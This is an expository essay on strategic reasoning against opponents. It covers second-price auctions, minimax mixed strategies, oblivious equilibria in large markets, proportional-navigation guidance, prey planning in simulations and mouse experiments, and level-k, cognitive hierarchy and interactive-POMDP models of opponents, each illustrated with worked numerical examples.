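In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the highest rival bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to a bidder. Bidding £120 instead of £100 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and the bidder then pays more than the painting is worth. Bidding £80 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between £80 and £100, and the bidder then misses a bargain. Bidding £100 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the rivals bid.

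If winners pay their own bids, as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, a bidder who values the item at £100 cannot make a profit by bidding £100. The best bid is just above the highest rival bid, so the bidder has to guess what that will be. A seller can spare bidders this guesswork by choosing the second-price rule, under which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Bidding one's own value stops being a dominant strategy if rivals know something about the item's worth. A company bidding for an oil field may win because its rivals drilled test wells and found little, so it needs to consider what their low bids imply. The seller may also be an opponent. If the seller can open the bids early and add a false one of £99, the bidder who offered £100 pays £99 and keeps only £1 of the gain.

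An action that is dominant in one round may be a bad policy over many, because dominance doesn't account for how the action will change the opponent's later behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Defecting is dominant in a single round, but over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting scores 14 and always cooperating scores 30.

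### The guard's best odds

The guard with two doors has no dominant action, because the right door to cover is the one the intruder tries. But the guard can cap the expected loss without knowing anything about the intruder's habits.

Suppose the guard covers door A with probability p. The expected loss is 9(1 − p) if the intruder tries A and 3p if the intruder tries B. Raising p reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

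9(1 − p) = 3p, which gives p = 3/4.

The guard should therefore cover A on three-quarters of nights, choosing at random each night. The expected loss is then 2.25 whichever door the intruder tries.

No policy can guarantee the guard a smaller expected loss, because an intruder who tries A a quarter of the time causes an expected loss of 2.25 whether the guard is at A (3 × 3/4) or at B (9 × 1/4). The guard's policy and this intruder's policy form an equilibrium if the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the intruder gains exactly what the guard loses. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions has such an equilibrium. The smallest expected loss that one side can guarantee equals the largest that the other can force. This result is called the *minimax theorem*, and the shared figure is the *value* of the game.

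The guard's protection holds if the intruder learns the odds, but not if the intruder learns which door the guard has picked tonight. An intruder who could see the guard would always use the other door, and the loss would average 3 × 3/4 + 9 × 1/4 = 4.5. The guard would then do better to stay at A and lose 3. The guard also has to know the losses at each door, because the right odds depend on them.

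The table compares the equilibrium policy with the best a guard could do by knowing what sort of intruder to expect.

| Intruder | Nightly loss from equilibrium policy | Nightly loss if the guard knows the intruder's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always tries A | 2.25 | 0 |
| Always tries B | 2.25 | 0 |
| Alternates by habit | 2.25 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Plays a best response | 2.25 | 2.25 |

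A guard who keeps to the equilibrium odds can expect to lose about 821 over a year to an intruder who always tries B. A guard who instead covers the door the intruder tried last would lose at most 3. Whether the guard should depart from the equilibrium to exploit such a habit depends on how much the guard would lose by misreading it.

A guard who follows the equilibrium policy does benefit from some of the intruder's mistakes. Suppose the building has a third door, C, where an intruder would cause a loss of only 1. The guard's best odds don't change, and C stays unguarded, because an intruder who uses it causes less damage than one who tries A or B does on average. An intruder who uses C out of ignorance saves the guard 1.25 a night. But the guard gains nothing from an intruder who uses A and B in the wrong proportions.

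### Shared interests and third players

In a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee holds against every opponent. An intruder who departs from the equilibrium, even by mistake, can't do better by it, and the guard loses only what the intruder gains, so the guard is no worse off.

When interests partly coincide, an opponent's mistake can hurt both sides. For example, if the second of the two firms sharing a market raises its output from the equilibrium 4 units to 6, its own profit falls from 16 to 12, and the first firm's falls to 8. Producing the equilibrium output doesn't protect the first firm from a rival that is aggressive, confused or trying to establish itself as the leader. No other output guarantees it a profit either, because a rival producing 12 units would drive the price to zero. Preparing for the worst case is useless, so the firm needs some idea of what its rival will do.

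A game with shared interests may also have several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right. Keeping left is an equilibrium policy, but it causes a crash if the other driver keeps right.

Adding a third player can break the guarantee even when the gains and losses always sum to zero. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them £1 each. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each expects to break even. If two of them always choose heads while the third still tosses a coin, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of £1 a round. The third player could notice the pattern and stop the losses by choosing heads too. But if the other two secretly agree on a new random choice each round, the third will lose an average of £1 a round whatever they do.

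### Small firms in large markets

Adding a few players weakens the guarantee, but in a very large group each player may have so little effect that the others can ignore them. *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008) examines when a firm can make good decisions without watching its competitors.

In their model, each firm has a quality level, which might stand for its product, productivity or capacity. A firm can invest to raise its quality, but the result depends partly on luck. Its profit depends on its own quality and on how many competitors there are at each level. Firms leave if offered enough to close, and new ones can enter by paying a setup cost.

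The usual solution is a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which each firm's decisions depend on the current state of the whole industry and are best responses to the other firms' policies. The number of possible states soon becomes unmanageable. For an industry of 20 firms with 40 quality levels, storing one policy would take more than 20 million gigabytes of memory.

Weintraub and colleagues propose an *oblivious equilibrium*, in which each firm bases its decisions only on its own quality and the industry's long-run average. Together, the firms' decisions must produce the average they assumed.

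1. Suppose that the number of firms at each quality level never changes.
2. Find the best policy for investing and leaving, given those numbers.
3. Calculate the long-run average number of firms at each level if every firm follows that policy and new firms enter at a constant average rate.
4. The policy and entry rate form an oblivious equilibrium if these averages match the numbers in step 1 and new firms expect only to recover their setup costs. (If entry would lose money, no firms enter.)

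The computing needed for step 2 depends on the number of quality levels, not the number of firms, so the method can handle industries with thousands of firms.

The approximation relies on luck averaging out across many firms. Suppose five firms enter each year, and each spends an average of four years at a certain quality level. That level will contain 20 firms on average. In the model, the number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, so it typically varies by about 4.5 firms, or 22%. If 500 firms enter each year, the average is 2,000 and the typical variation is about 45, or 2%, so a firm that assumes the number is always 2,000 will rarely be far wrong.

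A large number of firms is not enough, though. Weintraub and colleagues give the example of Microsoft in the software industry. A policy that took no notice of Microsoft would do badly even if there were thousands of other software firms. Their main theorem therefore includes a *light-tail condition*. Let g(x) be the largest proportional change in any firm's profit that could result from a small change in the share of firms at quality level x. For any small number ε, there must be a quality level z such that

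E[g(x) · 1{x > z}] ≤ ε

in markets of every size. Here x is the quality of a firm picked at random, and 1{x > z} equals 1 if that quality is above z and 0 otherwise. In other words, firms above some quality level must be so rare that their expected influence on other firms is negligible, and this must remain true as the market grows.

If this and some technical conditions hold, the average benefit of tracking every competitor shrinks to zero as the market grows. The theorem averages over the states the industry is likely to be in, so an oblivious firm may still make a poor decision in an unusual state, such as just after a wave of closures.

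Extending the two-firm example to ten firms shows why a firm's size matters more than the number of competitors. If all ten react to one another, each produces about 1.09 units and earns about 1.19. If one firm instead commits to 6 units and the other nine respond, each of the nine produces 0.6, the price is 0.6, and the leader earns 3.6. Anticipating the response roughly triples the leader's earnings, even in this crowded market, because the leader can grow to supply over half of it. If its factory could make only 1.09 units, anticipating the response would gain it nothing.

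The number of firms needed for the approximation to work varies widely. The 2005 working-paper version by Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy reports that the approximation was often useful for industries with hundreds of firms, and sometimes for those with tens. The 2008 article mentions one example where it worked well even though the four largest firms had almost the whole market, and another where it failed until there were more than a thousand firms.

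Oblivious firms also can't maintain an unspoken agreement to keep prices high or investment low, because each firm would have to notice and punish any rival that broke it. Weintraub and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of their method as one that selects non-collusive equilibria.

A planner whose actions affect everyone at once can't treat their average behaviour as fixed, even if it is one actor among many. A single shop can take the average behaviour of other shops as given when it sets its opening hours, but a government that taxes all of them can't, because the tax will change that average. Lucas identified this problem.

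### Steering by the line of sight

A missile chasing an aircraft has only one opponent, whose movements matter a great deal. Yet for decades, most missiles steered by *proportional navigation*, a rule that does not forecast where the target will turn.

The rule is based on the *line of sight*, the straight line from the pursuer to the target. If this line keeps the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. Sailors use the same principle to recognise a ship on a collision course. If the line turns, the pursuer is going to miss, so it turns in the same direction. Its sideways acceleration is

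a = N × V × ω,

where V is the speed at which the gap is closing, ω is the rate at which the line of sight is turning, and N is a fixed number that the designer chooses. Suppose the gap is closing at 500 metres a second and the line of sight is turning at 0.01 radians a second, a little over half a degree. With N = 3, the pursuer accelerates sideways at 15 metres per second squared, about one and a half times the acceleration due to gravity. When the line stops turning, so does the pursuer. If the target swerves, the line starts to turn again and the pursuer responds.

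Ho, Bryson and Baron (1965), in *Differential games and optimal pursuit-evasion strategies*, asked how a pursuer should steer when its target is also manoeuvring as well as it can. In a *differential game*, the players act continuously, so a strategy specifies how to steer at every moment. In their game, the pursuer tries to be close to the target at a fixed finishing time, while the target tries to get away. Each has limited energy for manoeuvring and knows the other's position, velocity and capabilities.

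The solution depends on a single quantity, the distance by which the pursuer would miss if neither side manoeuvred again. At each moment, both sides should accelerate in proportion to that distance, by amounts that also depend on the time left. For a pursuer that is already close to a collision course and wants to be sure of a hit, the solution reduces to proportional navigation with

N = 3 / (1 − c_e/c_p),

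where c_e and c_p measure the manoeuvring energy of the evader and the pursuer.

| Target's energy as a share of the pursuer's | Best value of N |
|---|---|
| 0% (cannot manoeuvre) | 3 |
| 20% | 3.75 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 80% | 15 |

Engineers had already found from experience that N should be between 3 and 5. Ho and colleagues showed that these values suit targets with up to 40% of the pursuer's energy.

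In this game, the pursuer loses nothing by reacting. It needs to know how well the target can manoeuvre, but not which way it will turn, because it can measure the effect of each turn and correct for it immediately. The designer has done the strategic reasoning in advance and put the result into one number, N. A pursuer that used N = 3 against a target with 40% of the pursuer's energy would follow a rule of the right form but respond too weakly.

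The result doesn't hold if the target has more energy than the pursuer, because the pursuer then can't be sure of catching it. The result also assumes that both sides respond instantly and can turn as sharply as they like, within their total energy. A real missile takes time to respond and can turn only so fast. *Optimal evasion against a proportionally guided pursuer* (1986), a Virginia Tech thesis, studies the best escape for a target that knows the pursuer is using proportional navigation with a fixed N. It gives both sides a response lag and allows for limits on their acceleration. Under these conditions, a target that knows the rule can exploit it, for example by timing a turn so that the pursuer responds too late.

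According to Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques*, proportional navigation worked well up to the early 1970s. By the middle of that decade, engineers expected it might fail against the next generation of targets, such as highly manoeuvrable aircraft and supersonic cruise missiles. Missiles would be able to out-turn these targets by a smaller margin. The engineers turned to optimal control theory for new guidance laws.

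### Prey that plan and prey that act by habit

Animals in a chase must also choose between quick, automatic responses and slower planning. Mugan and MacIver (2020) used simulations to find out where planning helps in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*.

The simulated prey tries to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The predator chases it three-quarters of the time, moves at random otherwise, and is on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. One type of prey plans by simulating up to 5,000 future positions before each move, using an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves. The other type acts by habit. It picks a route that a planning prey has survived, favouring routes that have worked for it before, and follows that route to the end whatever the predator does.

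On an open grid, prey that acted from habit survived about as often as prey that planned. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edges, so the prey had little to decide. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. They measured clutter by *entropy*, which is zero on an empty grid and highest when obstacles fill half of it. Planning prey survived significantly more often than habitual prey when entropy was between 0.4 and 0.6 (obstacles on roughly 8% to 15% of the squares). The difference wasn't significant with fewer or more obstacles.

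In dense clutter, the prey has few routes to choose from. In moderate clutter, which resembles savanna, it has many, and the best one depends on where the predator goes. Planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator out of the way, which requires a clear view. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to five squares or fewer in this terrain, planners did no better than habitual prey whose sight was not limited. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024) applies the same reasoning to fish, which see most things only when already within striking range and rely on very fast escape reflexes.

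Mugan and MacIver tested prey that followed habits in enclosed areas and switched to planning when it entered or crossed open, well-connected ones. Its survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned every move.

The habitual prey can't even turn round when it meets the predator. It is less flexible than a reactive planner, so comparing it with the planners doesn't quite test planning against reacting. Some of the planners' advantage may come from responding to what they see. A prey that turned away from any visible predator, without looking further ahead, would have helped to separate the effect of reacting from that of planning.

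It also matters that the predator follows a fixed rule and never learns which routes the prey prefers. On the open grid, a predator that did learn could wait by the edge and catch prey relying on a habit that had always worked before. Mugan and MacIver modelled planning in only one animal because modelling it in both would have taken too much computing, and they don't expect this to affect their main findings. That seems reasonable for the savanna-like terrain, where planning already helped, but less convincing for the open grid, where the success of habit depends on the predator not noticing it.

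Later experiments replaced the simulated animals with live mice and a robot. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022), two mice had to cross an arena about 2.3 metres wide, with obstacles, to reach a reward. The robot chased any mouse in its line of sight and otherwise searched hidden places at random. If it got close enough, it fired a puff of air. The mice avoided the puff in 86% of 230 runs.

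The researchers then tried to match this figure with a computer-controlled prey. In simulation, a standard planning program had to sample 175,000 possible lines of play before each move, mostly in places where planning made little difference. A selective program needed only about 100. It considered new routes only where the surroundings change sharply between open and enclosed, such as at the edge of an obstacle. A mouse moving at normal speed crosses from one cell of the arena to the next in about 150 milliseconds. The computer could sample only about 1,000 lines in that time, and the standard program would have needed roughly 20 seconds per move.

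*A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) compared open and cluttered arenas. Two mice in an open arena responded to the robot by running fast along the walls, much like the simulated prey. Eight mice in an arena with obstacles took varied routes. On average, each mouse's routes fell into about four groups while the robot was there and about one after the researchers removed it. The mice also took longer paths and paused more often when they faced the robot.

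All eight mice sometimes peeked at the robot from behind an obstacle, and sometimes appeared to bait it. A baiting mouse let the robot see it, retreated towards the entrance and waited for the robot to approach, then used its greater speed to run round the robot to the exit. Such a mouse behaves as if it expects the robot to respond to it. But the robot's rule never changed and the mice had several days to practise, so they could have learned the trick by trial and error without predicting anything. Lai and colleagues also identified these examples by eye, and compared only two mice in the open with eight among obstacles.

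Live opponents can adapt in ways the robot couldn't. *Catch me if you can* (2024) describes wild striped field mice filmed near Warsaw between 2020 and 2023. A mouse fleeing from another animal would run into a test chamber and dodge its pursuer there. The paper calls this a "deceptive dodge" and considers it suggestive of intentional deception. Predicting an opponent should help with a dodge that works only if the pursuer misjudges the next move, but footage of a successful dodge doesn't show that the mouse made such a prediction.

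### Searching one's own moves more deeply

Espinosa and colleagues' selective program saved effort by planning at fewer places, but a program can also do so by leaving the opponent out of its search. An online textbook from the University of Queensland recommends this for some games because a player controls only its own actions and may do better to study those thoroughly.

Ignoring the opponent's replies lets a program look further ahead in the same time. Suppose a player has 30 possible moves each turn, the opponent has 30 possible replies, and the program has time to examine 810,000 sequences. If it ignores the opponent, it can look four of its own moves ahead, because 30⁴ is 810,000. If it includes every reply, it can look only two of its own moves ahead. The textbook also suggests considering only the opponent's most promising replies as a compromise. With three replies to each move,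 the program can look three of its own moves ahead, since (30 × 3)³ is 729,000, but it may leave out the reply that would ruin the plan.

The textbook's main example of a game that suits this approach is Scrabble, in which players make words from lettered tiles that their opponents can't see. Players mostly think about their own tiles and have little influence over what their opponents can do. A simple Scrabble program can rank each possible play by adding the points it scores to an estimate of how useful the remaining tiles will be. The textbook warns against ignoring the opponent in chess and Go, where players capture or surround each other's pieces. A chess program that ignored the opponent's replies would take a defended pawn with its queen and plan several more captures with that queen, even though the opponent could capture it on the next move.

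The textbook presents this as practical advice and gives no measurements, but an example shows when it should work. Suppose two Scrabble plays leave equally useful tiles, but one scores 30 points and the other 26. A program that ignores the opponent chooses the first. That choice is right if the opponent can expect to score 35 points after either play, and it is still right if the first play raises the opponent's expected score to 37. But if the first play opens up a valuable square and raises that score to 45, the program gains 4 points and gives away 10. The program can ignore the opponent as long as the difference in score between its own plays is larger than the difference in the opponent's expected score after them.

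In a game like Scrabble, whether predicting the opponent's reply is worth the effort can change as the game goes on. Early on, the opponent could hold almost any combination of tiles, so predicting the reply takes a lot of work and reveals little. Once no tiles are left to draw, a player who has kept track of the tiles played knows exactly which ones the opponent holds. Predicting the reply is then much easier, and it may be worth giving up a few points to block the only place where the opponent could play a Q.

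## Reasoning about an opponent who reasons about you

A guard who covers door A on three nights out of four, chosen at random, loses 2.25 a night on average, however clever the intruder is. To do better, the guard has to predict which door the intruder will try. But the intruder may be trying to predict the guard, and then each needs to know what the other expects. An equilibrium ends this regress by requiring every prediction to be right at once. Another approach starts with an agent that predicts nothing and adds levels of prediction one at a time.

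### Levels of reasoning

A *level-0* agent follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random or taking the most obvious option. A *level-1* agent plays the best response to level 0, a *level-2* agent plays the best response to level 1, and so on.

In the standard illustration, a guessing game, many people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) traces the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would choose.

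- Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50.
- A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks two-thirds of it, 33.3.
- A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33.3, and picks 22.2.
- A level-3 player expects 22.2, and picks 14.8.

Each further level cuts the guess by a third, and the guesses approach 0, the only equilibrium. In experiments, the group's average is typically between 20 and 35. If it is 30, the winning number is 20. A level-2 guess then misses by about 2 and a level-3 guess by about 5, while a player who works out the equilibrium and guesses 0 misses by 20. When the same group plays repeatedly, the average moves close to 0, so the best depth of reasoning changes with experience.

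### One level too deep

The harm of reasoning too deeply is easier to see with the two doors. An intruder does three times as much damage through door A as through door B. Suppose a level-0 intruder simply tries A and a level-0 guard covers it. A level-1 guard expects the intruder at A and covers it, while a level-1 intruder expects the guard at A and tries B. A level-2 guard expects that switch and covers B.

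| Guard | Loss if intruder is at level 0 (tries A) | Loss if intruder is at level 1 (tries B) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (covers A) | 0 | 3 |
| Level 2 (covers B) | 9 | 0 |
| Random, A on three nights in four | 2.25 | 2.25 |

When the intruder doesn't think at all, the level-1 guard loses nothing, but the level-2 guard suffers the largest possible loss because that guard's reasoning, though sound, assumes an intruder who does think.

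Reasoning at higher levels doesn't help the guard settle on a door, because the guard's choices from level 0 upwards repeat the cycle A, A, B, B. In the guessing game, deeper reasoning at least leads towards an equilibrium, but here it helps only if the guard knows how deeply the intruder is thinking.

A guard may be unsure whether the intruder is at level 0 or level 1. Covering A is the better choice whenever the intruder's chance of trying it is above one quarter, so the guard should cover A unless at least 75% sure of facing level 1.

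### Facing a mixture of levels

Camerer and colleagues build this kind of weighing into their *cognitive hierarchy* model. A player who takes k steps of reasoning believes that the other players take between 0 and k − 1 steps. If f(h) is the true share of players who take h steps, the player believes the share to be

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for h < k,

and zero for h = k or more. The player gets the relative numbers of shallower thinkers right, but overlooks everyone who thinks as deeply or more deeply. Camerer and colleagues justify this by pointing to evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. They also tried letting players recognise others at their own level, and the model fitted five sets of data less well.

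Camerer and colleagues use the Poisson distribution for the true share of players who take k steps of reasoning, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. The ratio of k-step players to (k − 1)-step players is τ/k, which falls as k rises. They relate this decline to the limits of working memory.

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. In the guessing game, a two-step player considers only the first two groups, and believes that 40% of the others are guessing at random and 60% are guessing 33.3. That gives an average of 40, so the player picks 26.7. The table compares these guesses with those of a player who assumes that everyone else takes exactly one step fewer.

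| Steps | Guess if everyone else is one level below | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |

The average guess in the whole hierarchy is 33.5, so the winning number is 22.3. In the right-hand column, each extra step brings the player closer to that number, but by less each time. The fourth step improves the guess by about 1 and the fifth by less than 0.4. In the middle column, every step after the second takes the player further from 22.3.

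The model can also explain why people sometimes act almost as an equilibrium predicts. In one type of experiment, players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them, say 30%. Zero-step players choose at random, so half of them enter. One-step players expect half of all players to enter, so they stay out. Two-step players expect only 20% to enter, so they go in, and everyone who thinks further stays out. With τ = 1.5, about 36% of players enter. This is fairly close to the equilibrium of 30%, even though most players are wrong about the others.

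Camerer and colleagues estimated a median τ of 1.61 across 24 guessing-game data sets, and reported that values between 1 and 2 explain results from nearly 100 games. Because these figures describe groups, a planner can use them to make a reasonable starting guess about a stranger, but not to tell whether a particular intruder is at level 0 or level 1.

### Payoff tables inside payoff tables

A planner often knows something about a particular opponent, such as what the opponent wants. The *recursive modelling method*, which Gmytrasiewicz, Durfee and others developed in the early 1990s, organises such knowledge. *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality* (Vidal and Durfee, 1995) describes a planner that stores a table of its own payoffs for every combination of actions. For each other agent, the planner can also store the table it believes that agent uses, then the tables it believes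 that agent attributes to others, and so on. Where its knowledge ends, it assumes that every action is equally likely. It solves the innermost tables first and uses each result to solve the table above.

The guard's decision depends on how much the guard knows.

1. If the guard knows only the guard's own losses, either door seems equally likely. Covering A costs 1.5 on average and covering B costs 4.5, so the guard covers A.
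2. Suppose the guard also knows what the intruder stands to gain, but has no idea what the intruder expects. The imagined intruder thinks the guard is equally likely to be at either door, and tries A for an average gain of 4.5. The guard still covers A.
3. Now suppose the guard also believes that the intruder knows the guard's losses. The imagined intruder works through step 1, expects the guard at A and tries B. The guard covers B.

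With two agents, the planner solves a chain of tables, one per layer. With four agents, each table leads to three more, one for each other agent. One layer then takes 1 table in total, two layers take 4, three take 13 and four take 40.

### Tracking what the opponent believes

The recursive modelling method analyses one decision at a time and has no way to learn about the opponent between decisions. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends it to longer contests in which neither side can see everything.

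Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi start from the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a version of the Markov decision process (MDP) for a planner that can't see the state directly. The planner stores a *belief*, which gives a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every observation. As in an ordinary MDP, any other agent becomes part of the fixed transition probabilities. They point out that the planner therefore can't update its view of the other agent as the two interact.

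In an *interactive POMDP*, the planner's belief covers pairs (s, m), where s is a state of the world and m is a model of the other agent. Some models are simple, such as an agent that chooses at random or one that takes each action with a fixed but unknown frequency. Others describe an agent that chooses the best action given its own abilities, preferences and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the planner.

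Suppose the planner takes action a and observes o, and the other agent takes action b and observes something else, which we can call w. The planner's new belief is

new belief in (s′, m′) ∝ Σ_{s,m} old belief in (s, m) × Σ_b P(b | m) P(s′ | s, a, b) P(o | s′, a, b) × Σ_w P(w | s′, a, b) · 1{m becomes m′ after b and w}.

Reading the formula from left to right, the planner does the following for each pair it thinks possible.

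1. Use the model to predict the other agent's action.
2. Work out how both actions would change the world.
3. Give more weight to possibilities that make its own observation likely.
4. Consider everything the other agent might have observed.
5. Revise the other agent's beliefs accordingly, inside the model.

The fifth step is a nested belief update. If the other agent has a model of the planner, the planner must also update its estimate of that model.

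Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1. A player who listens hears a growl and places it on the correct side 85% of the time. With one turn left, opening a door is better than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes the player only 85% sure, but two from the same side make the player 97% sure.

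A second player now joins the game, with the same payoffs and equally good hearing. If either player opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door for the next turn. A player who is listening may hear a creak when the other opens a door, but creaks are also sometimes misleading. If the planner has heard two growls from the left, and a creak with the second, the first growl may be out of date. The planner's best action depends on its model of the other player.

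| Planner's model of the other player | Chance that the other opened a door, given the creak | Confidence that the tiger is on the left | Expected result of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens each door 10% of the time | 61% | 89.6% | −1.4 |
| Started at the same time and has heard one growl | 0% | 97% | +6.7 |
| Was already sure enough to open a door | 100% | 85% | −6.5 |

The first row is the ordinary POMDP, which treats the other player as noise. In the second row, the planner works out that one growl can't make the other player sure enough to open a door, so the creak must be a false alarm. The same sounds justify opening the door in the second row but not in the other two.

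Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that a planner can change another agent's beliefs only by doing something that the other agent may observe. An intruder who tries door B for a month as bait influences the guard this way. To predict how the guard will interpret the visits, the intruder needs a model of a guard who draws conclusions about intruders. In this framework, that takes at least two levels, because a level-0 guard treats the intruder as noise.

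### Why each level costs so much

If the planner considers M models at each level and reasons to depth l, it has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 at depth one, 100 at depth two and 1,000 at depth three.

A single POMDP can be very hard to solve, because a policy must specify an action after every possible series of observations. In the two-player tiger game, a player has three actions and can hear any of six combinations of sounds each turn, which gives 2,187 possible policies for two turns and about 3 × 10²⁰ for three. Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but the general problem remains hard. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that if the contest has no fixed end, no algorithm can solve every case exactly.

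Unlimited depth is also impossible in principle. To predict any opponent, a planner would need to model opponents who were modelling the planner, so its model would have to include itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting contradiction to the *halting problem*, the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Their practical version stops at a chosen level of modelling, and they acknowledge that it could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

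Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation by keeping a random sample of possible beliefs at each level instead of the whole range. This makes beliefs easier to store and update, but it does not reduce the number of policies to search.

*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions for Interacting with Self-Interested Agents* (Hoang and Low, 2013) instead simplifies the model of the opponent, predicting its actions as if both sides could see the whole state of the world. Each side then needs only one policy for each level, which the program can reuse at every higher level. As in the cognitive hierarchy, an agent at a higher level faces a mixture of lower-level opponents. Planning requires solving six problems at level 3 and eight at level 4, so the number of problems rises steadily instead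 of multiplying.

In Hoang and Low's experiments, this method performed better than earlier approximations and took much less planning time. They expect the simplification to work well when the opponent has accurate senses and its actions usually have the intended effect. It fits the tiger game poorly because it predicts that the other player will open the prize door straight away, but a player with imperfect hearing would listen first.

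### Choosing which models to expand

Vidal and Durfee keep the nested tables but build only those that seem worth the time. At each point, the planner has a favoured action a. If it builds another table, it may change its prediction of what the others will do to b′, and its favoured action to a′. The gain is

P(a′, b′) − P(a, b′) − time cost,

where P is the planner's payoff. The time cost can rise steeply as a deadline approaches.

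Both payoffs in the formula use the new prediction, b′, including the payoff from the old action a. Suppose one of the two firms from the earlier example plans to produce 4 units, expecting its rival to produce 4 and its own profit to be 16. After further analysis, the firm works out that the rival will produce 6. Its best response is now 3 units, which earns 9. The rival was going to produce 6 anyway, so the original plan would have earned only 8. The analysis was therefore worth 1, less the time it took, and would have been worth nothing if it hadn't changed the firm's plan. If the firm compared 9 with 16 instead, it would wrongly conclude that the analysis had cost it 7.

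The new prediction isn't available until the planner has built the table, so the planner estimates it from what happened in similar situations. It builds the table with the highest expected gain, and repeats this until no table has an expected gain above zero.

This rule can make a planner stop too early. Adding the intruder's table leaves the guard's choice at A, and only the next table changes it to B. A guard who judged each table by its immediate effect would never reach the second one. Vidal and Durfee suggest that a planner could accept a slightly negative expected gain to allow for such cases.

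They tested the rule in a simulation where four predators try to surround a prey on a grid. Each table had 2,500 entries, because it covered every combination of moves by the five animals. The results are averages of at least 20 runs.

| Method | Average number of tables | Average time to surround the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Each predator heads straight for the prey | none | 42.0 |
| One layer | 1 | never |
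| Two layers | 4 | 23.4 |
| Three layers | 13 | 22.4 |
| Four layers | 40 | 17.3 |
| Selective rule | 4.2 | 18.5 |

The selective rule did nearly as well as four full layers while building about a tenth as many tables. If building a table takes 1% as long as making a move, predators using the selective rule need about 19 units of time in total, and those using four full layers need about 24.

Those totals exclude the preparation, in which Vidal and Durfee ran the full method to three or four layers on random situations and stored the results. The selective predators could then look up what a deeper analysis would probably find. The stored results would be less useful against an opponent who behaved in an unfamiliar way. The test also provides little evidence about adversaries, because the predators were modelling their own teammates and the prey moved at random.

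### When people think further

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) model a player who keeps reasoning until the next step would take more effort than it is worth. The effort depends on the player's ability, and the step's value depends on the payoffs of the game. People don't build payoff tables, but they may also stop when another step doesn't seem worth the effort.

Their experiment uses a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who chooses exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens. If both choose the same number, each gets 10 extra. The obvious choice is 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best response to itself.

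A player can also do worse in this game by thinking one level too far. Against an opponent who chooses 20, a level-1 player chooses 19 and gets 39 tokens. A level-2 player chooses 18 and gets 18, while the opponent gets 20.

In one version of the model, the value of a step is the most the player could gain by changing their current choice. For example, a player who chooses 20 gets 20 if the opponent chooses 19, but could have had 38 by choosing 18, so the value of the first step is 18. The table applies this to the game with two different bonuses, using invented costs.

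| Step | Choice after this step | Cost | Value with a bonus of 20 | Value with a bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5 | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 | 17 | 40 | 21 | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 70 | 22 | 82 |
| 5 | 15 | 100 | 23 | 83 |

With the small bonus, this player stops after two steps. With the large one, the player takes four.

The player looks only one step ahead, so a difficult step can keep them from discovering that later steps are easy. Suppose the third step takes effort equivalent to a loss of 40, but a player who completes it sees the pattern and can then get to 11 with almost no effort. With the small bonus, the player still stops at 18.

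A player who can reason through four steps need not use them all. If the player thinks the opponent will take only one step and choose 19, the best choice is 18. The model distinguishes how far someone can think from how far they should think against a particular opponent. It also allows for an opponent who underestimates the player. If the opponent could take three steps but expects the player to choose 19, the opponent will choose 18, and the player should choose 17.

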